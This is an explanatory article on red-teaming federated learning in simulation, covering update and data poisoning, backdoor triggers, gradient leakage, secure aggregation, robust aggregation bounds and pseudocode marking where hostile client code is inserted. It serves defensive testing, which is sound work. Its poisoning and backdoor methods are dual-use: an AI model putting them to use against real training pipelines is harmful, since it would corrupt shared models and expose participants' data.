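# Red-teaming federated learning: testing training pipelines against attacks on model updates in simulation

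## Federated learning, model updates and red teaming

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Many participants, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold messages and photographs that make good training data but that few owners want copied to a data centre. Google now uses the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". Organisations face the same difficulty in sharing data. CDEI's *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), an introduction from a British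 government body and its American partner, gives the example of banks that want a joint fraud detector but may have no legal way to pool their customers' transactions.

The server receives only model updates from the clients, not their data, and it largely cannot verify those updates. A hostile client can therefore send an update that damages the shared model, and a hostile server can study an honest client's update for traces of private data. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find such weaknesses before somebody else does. In federated learning, most of this work happens in software that simulates the clients.

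### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, describe a typical round in five steps:

1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
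3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.
4. The clients send back their updates and the server combines them. It may drop the slowest clients once enough have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

In step 3 the client usually runs stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly), shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The model update is the difference between the parameters the client ends with and those it received. If the client takes only one step, the update is the gradient multiplied by a constant, so researchers often use "update" and "gradient" interchangeably.

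The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It is a weighted average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total across the clients in the round.

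In a simple case, a model has one parameter, currently 2.00, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Each client's weight is its share of the examples, so the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the clients send updates of +0.40, −0.20 and +0.10, the weighted average is 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.04, and the parameter becomes 2.04. A real model may have millions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each one.

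Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. The average of two models was bad when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg benefits from the same effect because every client in a round starts from the same model.

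### Phones, organisations and uneven data

The clients are phones and other small devices in cross-device federated learning, and a few organisations in cross-silo federated learning. The figures below are rough ranges from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical client | A phone | A hospital or bank |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most of them |
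| How often one client takes part | Probably once per model, if at all | Potentially every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | Relatively reliable |

An attacker who controls one phone among hundreds of millions may get a single chance to send a bad update, or none, while an attacker who controls one hospital in a group of ten can send one every round, see how it changes the model, and adjust the next.

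In both settings the data is usually non-IID. If it were IID ("independent and identically distributed"), each client's data would look like a random sample of everybody's. In practice clients differ in several ways at once. They hold different amounts of data. Some labels, such as "kangaroo" in a photo collection, are common in one place and rare or absent in another. Examples with the same label can look different from client to client, as parked cars do in places with and without snow, and two people may label the same sentence differently.

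Non-IID data matters for security because it makes honest clients' updates disagree. A hospital with unusual patients will send an unusual update, and a server that rejects unusual updates will reject the hospital's along with any attacker's. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, concludes that non-IID data makes poisoning worse because attackers can exploit the skew. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran well-known attacks with uneven data, uneven devices and more plausible numbers of attackers. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong lost much of their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. The study changed several conditions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but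 it suggests that non-IID data doesn't always help the attacker.

### Corrupting the model through an update

McMahan and colleagues left clients that send corrupted updates out of the original FedAvg experiments, listing them among the practical issues beyond the scope of their work. If the smallest client in the three-client example, with a weight of 0.1, sends +10.00 instead of +0.40, the average rises from 0.04 to 1.00 and the parameter goes to 3.00. Plain averaging does not limit the size of an update, so a client with little weight can compensate by sending larger numbers.

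Clients can also abuse the weights. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a set-up in which each client reports its own number of examples. If nobody checked, the smallest client could raise its weight from 10% to 91% by claiming 9,100 examples instead of its actual 100.

Researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of abnormal updates, but platforms have been slow to adopt them. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated-learning platforms and listed such a rule for only three.

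Attackers who corrupt a model have one of two broad aims. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. It is also called a "Byzantine attack", after an older distributed computing term for a component that may send anything. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while accuracy on everything else stays normal. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The finished model labels a green car with the mark as a bird but recognises other cars correctly. Some backdoors need no mark. For example, the attacker can train the model to label all green cars as birds.

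These aims sometimes overlap. For example, an attack that ruins the model for everyone except one small group of clients partly fits both. The distinction is still useful to a tester because the two kinds of damage show up in different measurements.

An attacker can also choose between poisoning the training data and poisoning the model update. In data poisoning, the client runs the server's training program faithfully, but on data that the attacker has altered, for instance by changing labels. In model update poisoning, the attacker skips or changes the training and writes the update directly, as in the +10.00 example. Update poisoning is more powerful, because the attacker can send any update that data poisoning could have produced, as well as many that it couldn't. Avent and colleagues infer that a defence that worked against update poisoning by an attacker who can see the model would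 also stop data poisoning. The attacker normally can see the model, because the server sends it to every client it selects.

Data poisoning is still worth testing separately, because it may be the only attack available to someone who can insert false records into a hospital's database but can't change its training software.

### Reading private data out of an update

The second direction of attack is from the server to the client's data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in the background section of their survey that model updates do not reflect private or personal information. This is not true in general, and the privacy attacks they cover contradict it.

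Keyboard models commonly have some parameters that each belong to a single word, and the gradient for those parameters is zero unless the word occurs in the training text. Anyone who can see a client's gradient can therefore tell from the non-zero entries which words the owner has typed recently. McMahan and colleagues pointed out a version of this problem in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning. The leak is harder to exploit for images, where attackers have to search for a picture that would have produced the update they hold, a technique known as gradient inversion.

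The person reading the update might run the server, have broken into it, or have intercepted an unprotected message sent to it. An "honest-but-curious" server follows the training procedure and only analyzes what it receives. A malicious server may also tamper with the training, which gives it more ways to extract data. Private information can also leak from the finished model, but that risk exists with any training method.

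Secure aggregation is the main cryptographic answer to a curious server. It lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing about any single update beyond what the sum implies. Bonawitz and colleagues build their protocol on masks that cancel out. Say that three clients, A, B and C, hold the values 12, 30 and 7, and that all arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

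- A and B agree on 55, A and C on 81, B and C on 20.
- A sends 12 + 55 + 81 = 148, which wraps to 48.
- B sends 30 − 55 + 20 = −5, which wraps to 95.
- C sends 7 − 81 − 20 = −94, which wraps to 6.

The server receives 48, 95 and 6, which look random. They sum to 149, which wraps to 49, the true total of 12, 30 and 7.

If a client drops out halfway, its partners' masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that those who remain can help the server remove the leftover masks. But if the server wrongly counts a client as lost and its update arrives late, the masks could be stripped from that update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second, private mask for each client. The remaining clients will help remove only one of the two kinds of mask for any given client. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third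 of the clients. Ten years later, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies a masking scheme of this type to recordings of brain activity.

The masks also protect attackers. A server that can't see individual updates can't detect that one of them is a hundred times too large. *SAFELearning* (2021), which proposes a way to detect backdoors under secure aggregation, points out that a hostile client can submit any parameters it likes and that the server often has no validation data to check the result. So a defence against attacks in one direction can make attacks in the other easier, and testing only one direction can give misleading results.

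### What a red team does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *red team* as a group of people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. They aim to improve its security by demonstrating what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders, the "blue team". In federated learning, the red team begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, it may specify how many clients the attacker controls, how often they take part, and whether they can coordinate. The team then attacks the training process as that attacker would and measures the result.

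An ordinary accuracy test would miss much of what a red team looks for. For example, if a test set of 10,000 images includes 20 green cars and a backdoored model classifies all 20 as birds, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. But the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that produce the output the attacker wants, is 100%. To find the backdoor, a tester has to measure the attack success rate, which requires knowing or guessing which inputs to try.

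A penetration test can miss poisoned model updates. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines penetration testing as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. A penetration tester might look for a bug that gives control of the server, but a poisoning client doesn't need one. It can use a valid account to send a correctly formatted update through the proper channel, and the harm comes from the server averaging that update as designed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also distinguish attacks on the learning process from conventional attacks on the platform it runs on. Many AI systems are exposed to both, so penetration testing and red teaming of the learning process can't replace each other.

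Vassilev and colleagues also explain why testing matters so much for machine learning defences. Most of these defences lack the kind of formal proof, common in modern cryptography, that a method is secure under stated conditions. People adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack can show that they don't. A fair trial of a defence therefore includes adaptive attacks, which the red team designs with knowledge of that defence.

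### Why rehearse in simulation

A simulation runs the server and all the clients as software, usually on public data, so the worst outcome of testing an attack is a ruined experiment. Planting a backdoor in a live keyboard model to see whether it works, by contrast, would put a compromised model on people's phones, and testing gradient inversion on real hospitals' updates would expose patients' data if it succeeded.

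Simulation has scientific advantages too. The tester holds every client's data and knows which clients are hostile, so can check the results against a known answer. The tester can also run the same training twice, with and without the attack, and attribute the difference to the attack. This comparison isn't possible on a live system, because phones come and go and their data changes. Researchers also use simulation because most of them have no access to millions of real devices, a reason Avent and colleagues give for federated research in general.

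The drawback of simulation is that the tester has to invent the clients. Most experiments with artificial non-IID data divide a standard dataset by label, which reproduces only one of the ways real clients differ. The tester also picks the number of attackers, and Chen and colleagues found that idealised choices of this sort often overstate the risk of poisoning. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* calls for exercises in a representative operational context, and a simulation meets that standard only as far as its assumptions match the deployment.

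Evidence from outside a single simulation can help to check those assumptions. A tester can calculate how often an attacker would get into a round from the number of clients and the way the server selects them. Experiments by an attack's designers can show that it works under some conditions, usually ones they chose. Benchmarks by independent researchers can test whether it still works when attacks and defences are compared on equal terms. Organised exercises, such as the UK-US prize challenges that ended in March 2023, can show what motivated people find in a specific system whose builders were trying to protect it. Simulated updates can't settle whether an attacker would bother with updates when there is an easier way in, but flaws in real federated-learning software are relevant evidence.

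## Calculating an attacker's reach before any test is run

A tester can learn a good deal about an attack without training a model. The number of hostile clients and the way the server selects participants determine how often the attacker gets into a round. Published theorems give the number of hostile updates that a robust aggregation rule can tolerate. These calculations need a threat model with specific numbers.

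### The threat model as a form

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and a tester can use those headings as a form. The table below shows the form completed for two invented attackers: a group that wants to spoil a phone keyboard's model, and an employee at one of ten hospitals.

| Entry | Keyboard attackers | Hospital employee |
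|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower accuracy for everyone | Plant a backdoor |
| Knowledge of the model | Current model, whenever one of their phones is selected | Current model, every round |
| Knowledge of other clients | None beyond their own phones | None |
| Knowledge of the defence | Aggregation rule | Aggregation rule and its settings |
| Control | The update itself | Training data only |
| Share of clients | 1,000 of 10 million | 1 of 10 |
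| Frequency | Whenever selected | Every round |

A test can easily overstate what the attacker knows. Some published attacks use honest clients' updates from the same round, which Chen and colleagues consider impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and could then miss the submission deadline. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) go further and assume that each infected device works alone. It knows its own data, its training code and the models it has received, but not the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker does know the rule, which is safer for a test because a defence that relies on keeping its design secret may fail once someone discovers it.

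Three of the choices (data or update, model visible or hidden, one-off or repeated poisoning) produce eight combinations, and Shejwalkar and colleagues keep only two of them for untargeted attacks. The first is data poisoning prepared once without seeing the model, since an attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to. The second is update poisoning adjusted every round, since an attacker who controls the update always sees the model, and one who sees the model is unlikely to settle for a weaker attack. This reasoning assumes that the clients are phones, where an attacker has to break into the device to see the model. The hospital employee in the table can see the model but change only the data. A cross-silo test should probably include that combination, even though Shejwalkar and colleagues discard it.

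### Compromised clients and fake ones

An attacker can take over real clients or register fake ones. According to Mouri and colleagues, earlier research suggests that a successful poisoning attack needs around 20% of the clients, which is 200,000 devices in a system of a million. Fake clients add to the total instead of replacing honest clients, so the attacker would need 250,000 of them to reach the same share. Each fake client is much cheaper than a compromised device because an emulator can run it, but it has to pass any check the server uses to verify that clients are genuine. It also has no owner and therefore no real data, which changes the knowledge entry on the form.

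Shejwalkar and colleagues don't consider fake clients because they assume that a production system blocks them. They argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but a tester should verify that the system does block fake clients before relying on the assumption.

For real devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.01% of clients when the attacker writes updates directly and 0.1% when the attacker only poisons data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, and nobody has counted compromised clients to confirm them. The cost of controlling a given percentage also depends on the size of the deployment. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could buy a phone to modify for about $25, so controlling 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5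 million, but 0.01% of 10 million would cost $25,000, before paying any engineers. Chen and colleagues, who also call their assumptions practical, assume the attacker controls 1% to 10% of clients, at least a hundred times the 0.01% limit.

### The chance of being selected

Say that 10 of 100 clients are hostile and the server selects 10 different clients at random each round. The chance that all ten are honest is 90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91, or about 33%, so at least one hostile client gets in about 67% of the time. With $N$ clients, $m$ of them hostile and $n$ selected, the general formula is

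$$P(\text{at least one hostile}) = 1 - \binom{N-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If the server draws clients independently each round, the chance that each of the next five rounds includes a hostile client is 0.67^5, or about 13%. An attacker who can wait will get five such rounds in a row after about 19 rounds on average.

Chen and colleagues use two calculations of this kind to argue that published attacks assume too much access, and neither is quite right. In the same setting of 100 clients and 10 per round, they calculate that an attacker must compromise 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 hostile clients in a round. That is correct if the server can draw the same client twice in one round. If it draws ten different clients, the answer is 69. The 99% requirement matters more than this small correction, because an attacker with only 10 hostile clients will still get at least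 4 of them in about 8 of every 1,000 rounds, which may be enough for some attacks.

Their second calculation, which matters more, underestimates the chance that a group of attackers can sustain an attack for five rounds. They write that if the server selects 10% of clients each round, a five-round attack has a 0.001% chance of happening, which makes it "almost impossible". That figure, 0.1 to the fifth power, is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row. A group of ten hostile clients needs only one member selected in each round, and the chance of that is the 13% above, more than 10,000 times higher.

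The table compares the small example with a cross-device system that has 10 million clients and selects 1,000 per round, using the limits of 0.01% and 0.1% from Shejwalkar and colleagues.

| | 10 hostile of 100 | 1,000 hostile of 10 million | 10,000 hostile of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients selected per round | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average hostile clients per round | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one in a round | 67% | 9.5% | 63% |
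| Chance of at least one in each of five given rounds | 13% | 0.0008% | 10% |
| One client's share of a round's updates | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first and last columns show nearly the same access, but a hostile client in the large system shares each round with 999 others instead of 9. A simulation with 100 clients can therefore get the frequency of attacks right and still exaggerate the influence of each one. An attacker with a single phone among 10 million has only a 9.5% chance of being selected at least once in 1,000 rounds.

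The hospital case doesn't need this arithmetic, because every client normally takes part in every round. It is less certain whether anyone could compromise a hospital. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to control updates in cross-silo training, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That is a judgement about organisations, and calculating selection probabilities can't confirm it.

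### How many hostile updates a rule can tolerate

Plain averaging can't withstand even one hostile client, according to *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing robust aggregation. Robust rules can withstand a limited number of hostile updates, $m$, out of the $n$ updates in a round. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values before averaging. Both need fewer than half of the updates to be hostile. Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and its variant Multi-Krum averages $c$ updates chosen this way. As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, Multi-Krum needs $n - c > 2m + 2$. With 10 updates in a round, the median and trimmed mean can tolerate 4 hostile ones. Multi-Krum can tolerate 3, and only if it keeps a single update.

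These limits apply to the clients selected in a round, while a threat model usually gives the hostile share of all clients. The hostile share in a round can differ from this by chance. If 10 of 100 clients are hostile and 10 are selected per round, the chance that a given round includes 5 or more hostile clients is 0.07%. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about 49%.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients a server should select to avoid this. Let $b/n$ be the hostile share of all clients, $\hat n$ the number selected, $\hat b$ the number of hostile updates the rule can tolerate, and $T$ the number of rounds. With probability at least $p$, no round exceeds the limit if the server selects everyone or if

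$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(\hat b/\hat n,\; b/n)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

$D$ measures how far apart the tolerated share and the true share are, so a wider safety margin allows smaller rounds. Suppose 10% of a very large population is hostile, the rule tolerates 40%, and the target is 99% confidence over 1,000 rounds. Then $D$ is about 0.31 and the server needs at least 37 clients. Selecting 40 and tolerating 16 meets this target. In the 100-client example, the server can more simply select 21 clients and set the rule to tolerate 10, which keeps the hostile clients in the minority even when all of them are selected.

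If hostile clients exceed the limit in a round, they can control the rule's output in that round, and the guarantee no longer holds. Later honest rounds may still repair the model. The guarantee also requires a known upper bound on the number of hostile clients, which a real operator is unsure about.

### Why uneven data leaves an error

With non-IID data, a robust rule can go wrong even when every client is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give a minimal example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. If about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, the average is close to 0, but Krum and the median output +1 or −1. They also trained a digit recogniser on 20 clients with uneven data and no attackers. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with the robust rules had mostly learned the most common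 digits and ignored the others. Testers should also run a defence with no hostile clients, because otherwise they might blame the attacker for this loss.

Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the problem with "bucketing". They shuffle the updates into small groups, average each group, and apply the robust rule to the averages, which resemble one another more than the original updates did. With groups of two, the median's accuracy in the same test rose to 95.6%, but the hostile share of the rule's inputs can double because one hostile client contaminates its whole group.

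Some error remains whatever rule the server uses to combine updates. For example, ten hospitals might train a model with one parameter. The value 0 best fits the data at nine of them, 10 seems to best fit the data at the tenth, and the error at each hospital grows with the square of the distance from its best value. The server knows that at most one hospital is hostile. If the tenth is honest, the best shared value is the average, 1. If the tenth is hostile and has invented its updates, the best value for the honest hospitals is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer. The safest answer is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

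Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. For any training method, there are cases in which the error remains at least proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$ no matter how many rounds of training are run, where $\delta$ is the hostile share and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ.

An analysis by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, shows that uneven data also lowers the number of hostile clients that any rule can tolerate. They describe the disagreement among honest clients with two numbers. $G$ covers disagreement that persists even when the model is at its best for the honest clients as a whole, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the size of their average gradient:

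$$\text{variance of honest gradients} \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\text{average honest gradient}\rVert^2$$

With $f$ hostile clients out of $n$, no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and below that point the worst-case error is still at least proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

The limit is the familiar one half when $B$ is 0 and falls to a quarter when $B^2$ is 2. With ten clients and $B^2 = 2$, the factor in front of $G^2$ is 1/6 for one hostile client and 1 for two, so the second hostile client makes the minimum error six times larger.

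Their experiments show a similar limit. They gave each of 10 honest clients images of a single digit, which is about as uneven as data can be, and added between 1 and 9 hostile clients. Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were hostile, even with an extra step to make honest updates more alike. Real hospitals' data is unlikely to be that extreme, so a quarter shouldn't become a standard limit. It is more useful to estimate $G$ and $B$ from simulated clients and see how close a deployment comes to its own limit, though Allouah and colleagues found tight values hard to obtain and used approximations.

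These lower bounds describe worst cases, and they may not apply if a model has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so $G$ is 0, and the minimum error falls to zero as long as the remaining disagreement is small enough. Karimireddy and colleagues believe that this holds in most realistic settings. In the example, a larger model could learn one behaviour for the tenth hospital's patients and another for the other hospitals' patients.

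A model that can fit every unusual client's data can also fit an attacker's unusual examples. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) attributes some backdoors to this capacity to memorise rare inputs. The theorems above concern the model's overall error, so a model could be well within their bound and still have a backdoor that makes it label every marked green car as a bird.

### Checking updates that the server cannot see

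Krum needs the distances between individual updates, and the median and trimmed mean need each client's value for every parameter. Under secure aggregation the server has only the sum, so it can't run any of them in the ordinary way. The clients and server could in principle compute a median with general-purpose cryptography that hides the inputs, but Lycklama and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive.

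Many deployments avoid the conflict between secure aggregation and robust aggregation rules by leaving one of them out. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, 7 offer secure aggregation, and only 2 of those (IBM FL and Flower) also list a robust rule. Even on a platform that offers both, a deployment may not be able to use them at the same time. The threat model should record whether secure aggregation is on, because that determines which defences are worth simulating.

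One defence that still works is a norm bound, which limits the size of each update, usually measured as the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. Checking it requires no comparison between clients, so each client can prove on its own that it complied. In the earlier three-client example, a hostile client took the parameter to 3.00 with an update of +10.00. With a bound of 0.50 on each update, the same client could take it only to 2.05, close to the honest result of 2.04. The bound also has to cover the weight given to each update, because a client that claimed 9,100 examples instead of 100 could still take the parameter to about 2.46 with an update of 0.50.

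The proof must reveal nothing else about the update. In RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built for this purpose, it works as follows:

1. The client sends its update as a set of cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server can't see the values inside, and the client can't change them later.
2. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden values are within the bound without revealing them.
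3. The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.
4. The server adds the accepted commitments together without opening them and recovers only the sum.

RoFL also fixes a weakness in ordinary secure aggregation, which protects honest clients' privacy but doesn't guarantee a correct sum when clients cheat. If a hostile client uses masks that don't match those it agreed with its partners, the total can be arbitrarily wrong. RoFL's server prevents this by checking that the masks are consistent. This protection requires the server to follow the protocol, but the updates stay private even if the server is malicious.

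Someone still has to choose the bound, and tightening it restricts the attacker but also slows training. A fixed bound becomes looser relative to honest updates, which shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues had clients report the sizes of their updates, then set the bound at 1.5 times the median. A minority of clients can't move the median very far by sending false reports, but the reports disclose a little about each client.

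In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, bounds stopped attackers who relied on a single greatly enlarged update, but not an attacker who took part in every round and trained the model on rare inputs, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. That backdoor needed 500 rounds to reach 50% success, and a similar one in a digit recogniser needed 75. Lycklama and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to keep this up in practice, because it would mean controlling more than 1% of all clients.

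The threshold seems to depend heavily on the size of a round, based on the selection formula. In the digit experiment, which selected 30 of 3,383 clients per round, an attacker with 1% of the clients would appear in about 26% of rounds and would need about 14% of them to appear in 99%. In rounds of 1,000, an attacker with 1% would appear practically every time, with about ten hostile clients per round. A hostile hospital appears in every round automatically. Norm bounds are therefore a stronger defence for phones than for small groups of organisations, at least against patient attackers.

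### What the calculations leave open

The selection formula assumes that every client is equally likely to be picked. Real servers select only eligible phones, and an attacker can keep a phone eligible all day by leaving it idle, charging and on wi-fi. If only 5% of honest phones are eligible at any moment, the 1,000 hostile phones among 10 million make up about 0.2% of the eligible phones, instead of 0.01%. The chance of at least one hostile phone in a round of 1,000 then rises from 9.5% to 86%. The 5% is an assumption, but an operator could measure the real figure from server logs. Limiting how often one device may take part would reduce the attacker's advantage.

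The theorems have a different weakness. Many of them give only the rate at which an error grows, so "at least proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$" may mean a loss of a tenth of a percentage point or of twenty, depending on constants that differ from model to model. Allouah and colleagues compared the upper bound in *Robust Distributed Learning* with actual training runs and found that the curves had similar shapes. But above a hostile share of one quarter, the bound predicted a larger error than the untrained model's, which made it useless as a forecast.

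Selection probabilities do not measure how much damage a hostile update does if it gets through. Eight rounds in 1,000 with four hostile clients might wreck a model, or honest clients might undo the harm within a few rounds. The outcome depends on the attack, the data, the model and the stage of training, so a tester has to train the model to find out.

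## How simulation software runs an attack

A tester usually trains the attacked model on a single computer, using simulation software. The software divides a dataset among the clients, selects some of them each round, trains a copy of the model for each one, combines the updates and records the results. An attack is a short piece of code inserted at one of these steps.

### Many clients on one machine

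A simulated client needs almost no computing power until the server selects it, because until then it is little more than an identification number and a share of the dataset. Flower's *Run simulations* explains how Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, runs the selected clients. The simulation engine starts several worker processes. Each worker creates a client, trains it, returns its update, deletes it and takes the next one from the queue. If a round needs 100 clients and the machine has room for only 8, the engine trains them 8 at a time.

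The scarcest resource sets the size of a batch. If each client needs one processor core and a quarter of a graphics card's memory, a machine with 10 cores and one card can train 4 clients at once. A run of 1,000 rounds with 100 clients per round involves 100,000 local training sessions. At six seconds each, they would take about a week one after another, or about 22 hours in batches of 8 if the clients in a batch don't slow one another down.

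Deleting clients between rounds can make an attack look weaker than it is. A hostile hospital that adjusts each update to the effect of its last one needs a record of what it sent. In Flower, a client keeps that record between rounds only if its code explicitly saves it. If the tester leaves that code out, the simulated hospital starts each round without the record and can't make the adjustment.

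### Dividing a dataset among the clients

Many experiments start from a standard dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, each with one of ten labels. To simulate IID data, the software shuffles the photographs and divides them evenly among the simulated clients. To simulate non-IID data, it usually draws random shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The setting α controls how uneven the shares are.

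Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, a benchmark for untargeted attacks, use a typical version of the method. For each label, the software draws one share per client and gives each client that share of the label's examples. With three clients and 600 pictures of cats, the draws might look like this:

| α | Client A | Client B | Client C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 192 | 210 | 198 |
| 1 | 330 | 204 | 66 |
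| 0.1 | 576 | 24 | 0 |

The software then makes a new draw for dogs, most of which might go to client C. At a low α, each client ends up with many examples of a few labels and few or none of the rest. The clients also end up with different total amounts of data.

The effect of α is easier to judge as a probability. With $K$ clients and a large dataset, the chance that two random examples with the same label belong to the same client is

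$$\frac{\alpha+1}{K\alpha+1}$$

With 10 clients, this is 10% for an even split, 19% when α is 0.9, 25% when it is 0.5, and 40% when it is 0.2. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found all three α values in published work, so two papers that both report "non-IID" results may have tested quite different conditions. BackFed itself uses 0.5, while Chen and colleagues use a milder 0.9 for the conditions they call practical.

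Some datasets are already divided by person. BackFed includes handwriting from 3,550 writers, Reddit posts from 83,293 users and a sentiment dataset from 660,120 users, who contributed an average of 2.4 examples each. Blades includes movement data from 30 volunteers who wore a phone at the waist. These datasets preserve differences between people that a Dirichlet split can't create, such as one person's way of writing a 7.

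### Selecting clients, combining updates and keeping records

The simulator can select clients at random or follow a schedule that guarantees the attacker a place. Dao and colleagues found published experiments with schedules that put the attacker into a single round, one round out of every few, or every round for a period. A schedule can assume something that would almost never happen under random selection. If 10 of 100 clients are hostile and the server selects 10 at random, it will select all 10 hostile clients about once in 17 trillion rounds. A schedule is still useful for measuring what happens once an attacker gets in, as long as the tester separately calculates how likely that is.

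In Blades, every client takes part in every round. Li and colleagues chose this so that random selection couldn't produce a round in which most clients were hostile. Their results therefore leave out such rounds, which would occasionally occur in a real cross-device system.

The simulator's version of FedAvg may also differ from the one in the deployment. BackFed weights all clients equally so that a hostile client can't gain influence by exaggerating its number of examples. This is a reasonable precaution, but if the deployed server weights clients by the number of examples they report, a test in BackFed will miss attacks in which a client claims, for example, 9,100 examples instead of 100.

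Finally, the software measures the model after each round and stores the results. NVIDIA says its open-source framework, NVIDIA FLARE, can send them to common tracking programs such as TensorBoard and MLflow. Keeping the results from every round matters because a summary can hide a collapse in accuracy. For each attack, ByzFL, the library from González and colleagues, takes the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, then reports the lowest of these figures across the attacks. A model that reached 90% in round 400 under one attack and fell to 10% by round 1,000 would still score 90% for that attack. TFLlib, the framework Chen and colleagues built for their study, instead averages the results from the last tenth of the rounds and reports how much they fluctuated. This would catch the collapse and is less sensitive to chance variation in the final round.

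### Where the hostile code goes

An attacker can interfere at three points in a client's training code. The pseudocode below marks all three, although an attack may use only one.

```
function client_update(global_model, data, hostile):
    if hostile: data = poison_data(data)              # data loader
    model = copy(global_model)
    for batch in data:
        gradient = compute_gradient(model, batch)
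        if hostile: gradient = poison_gradient(gradient)   # training loop
        model = model - learning_rate * gradient
    update = model - global_model
    if hostile: update = poison_update(update)        # outgoing update
    return update
```

Simulation software implements data poisoning in the data loader. In Blades, a label-flipping attack on ten labels takes a few lines of code, which replace each label $i$ with $9-i$ just before the client trains on a batch. An image labelled 2 is relabelled 7.

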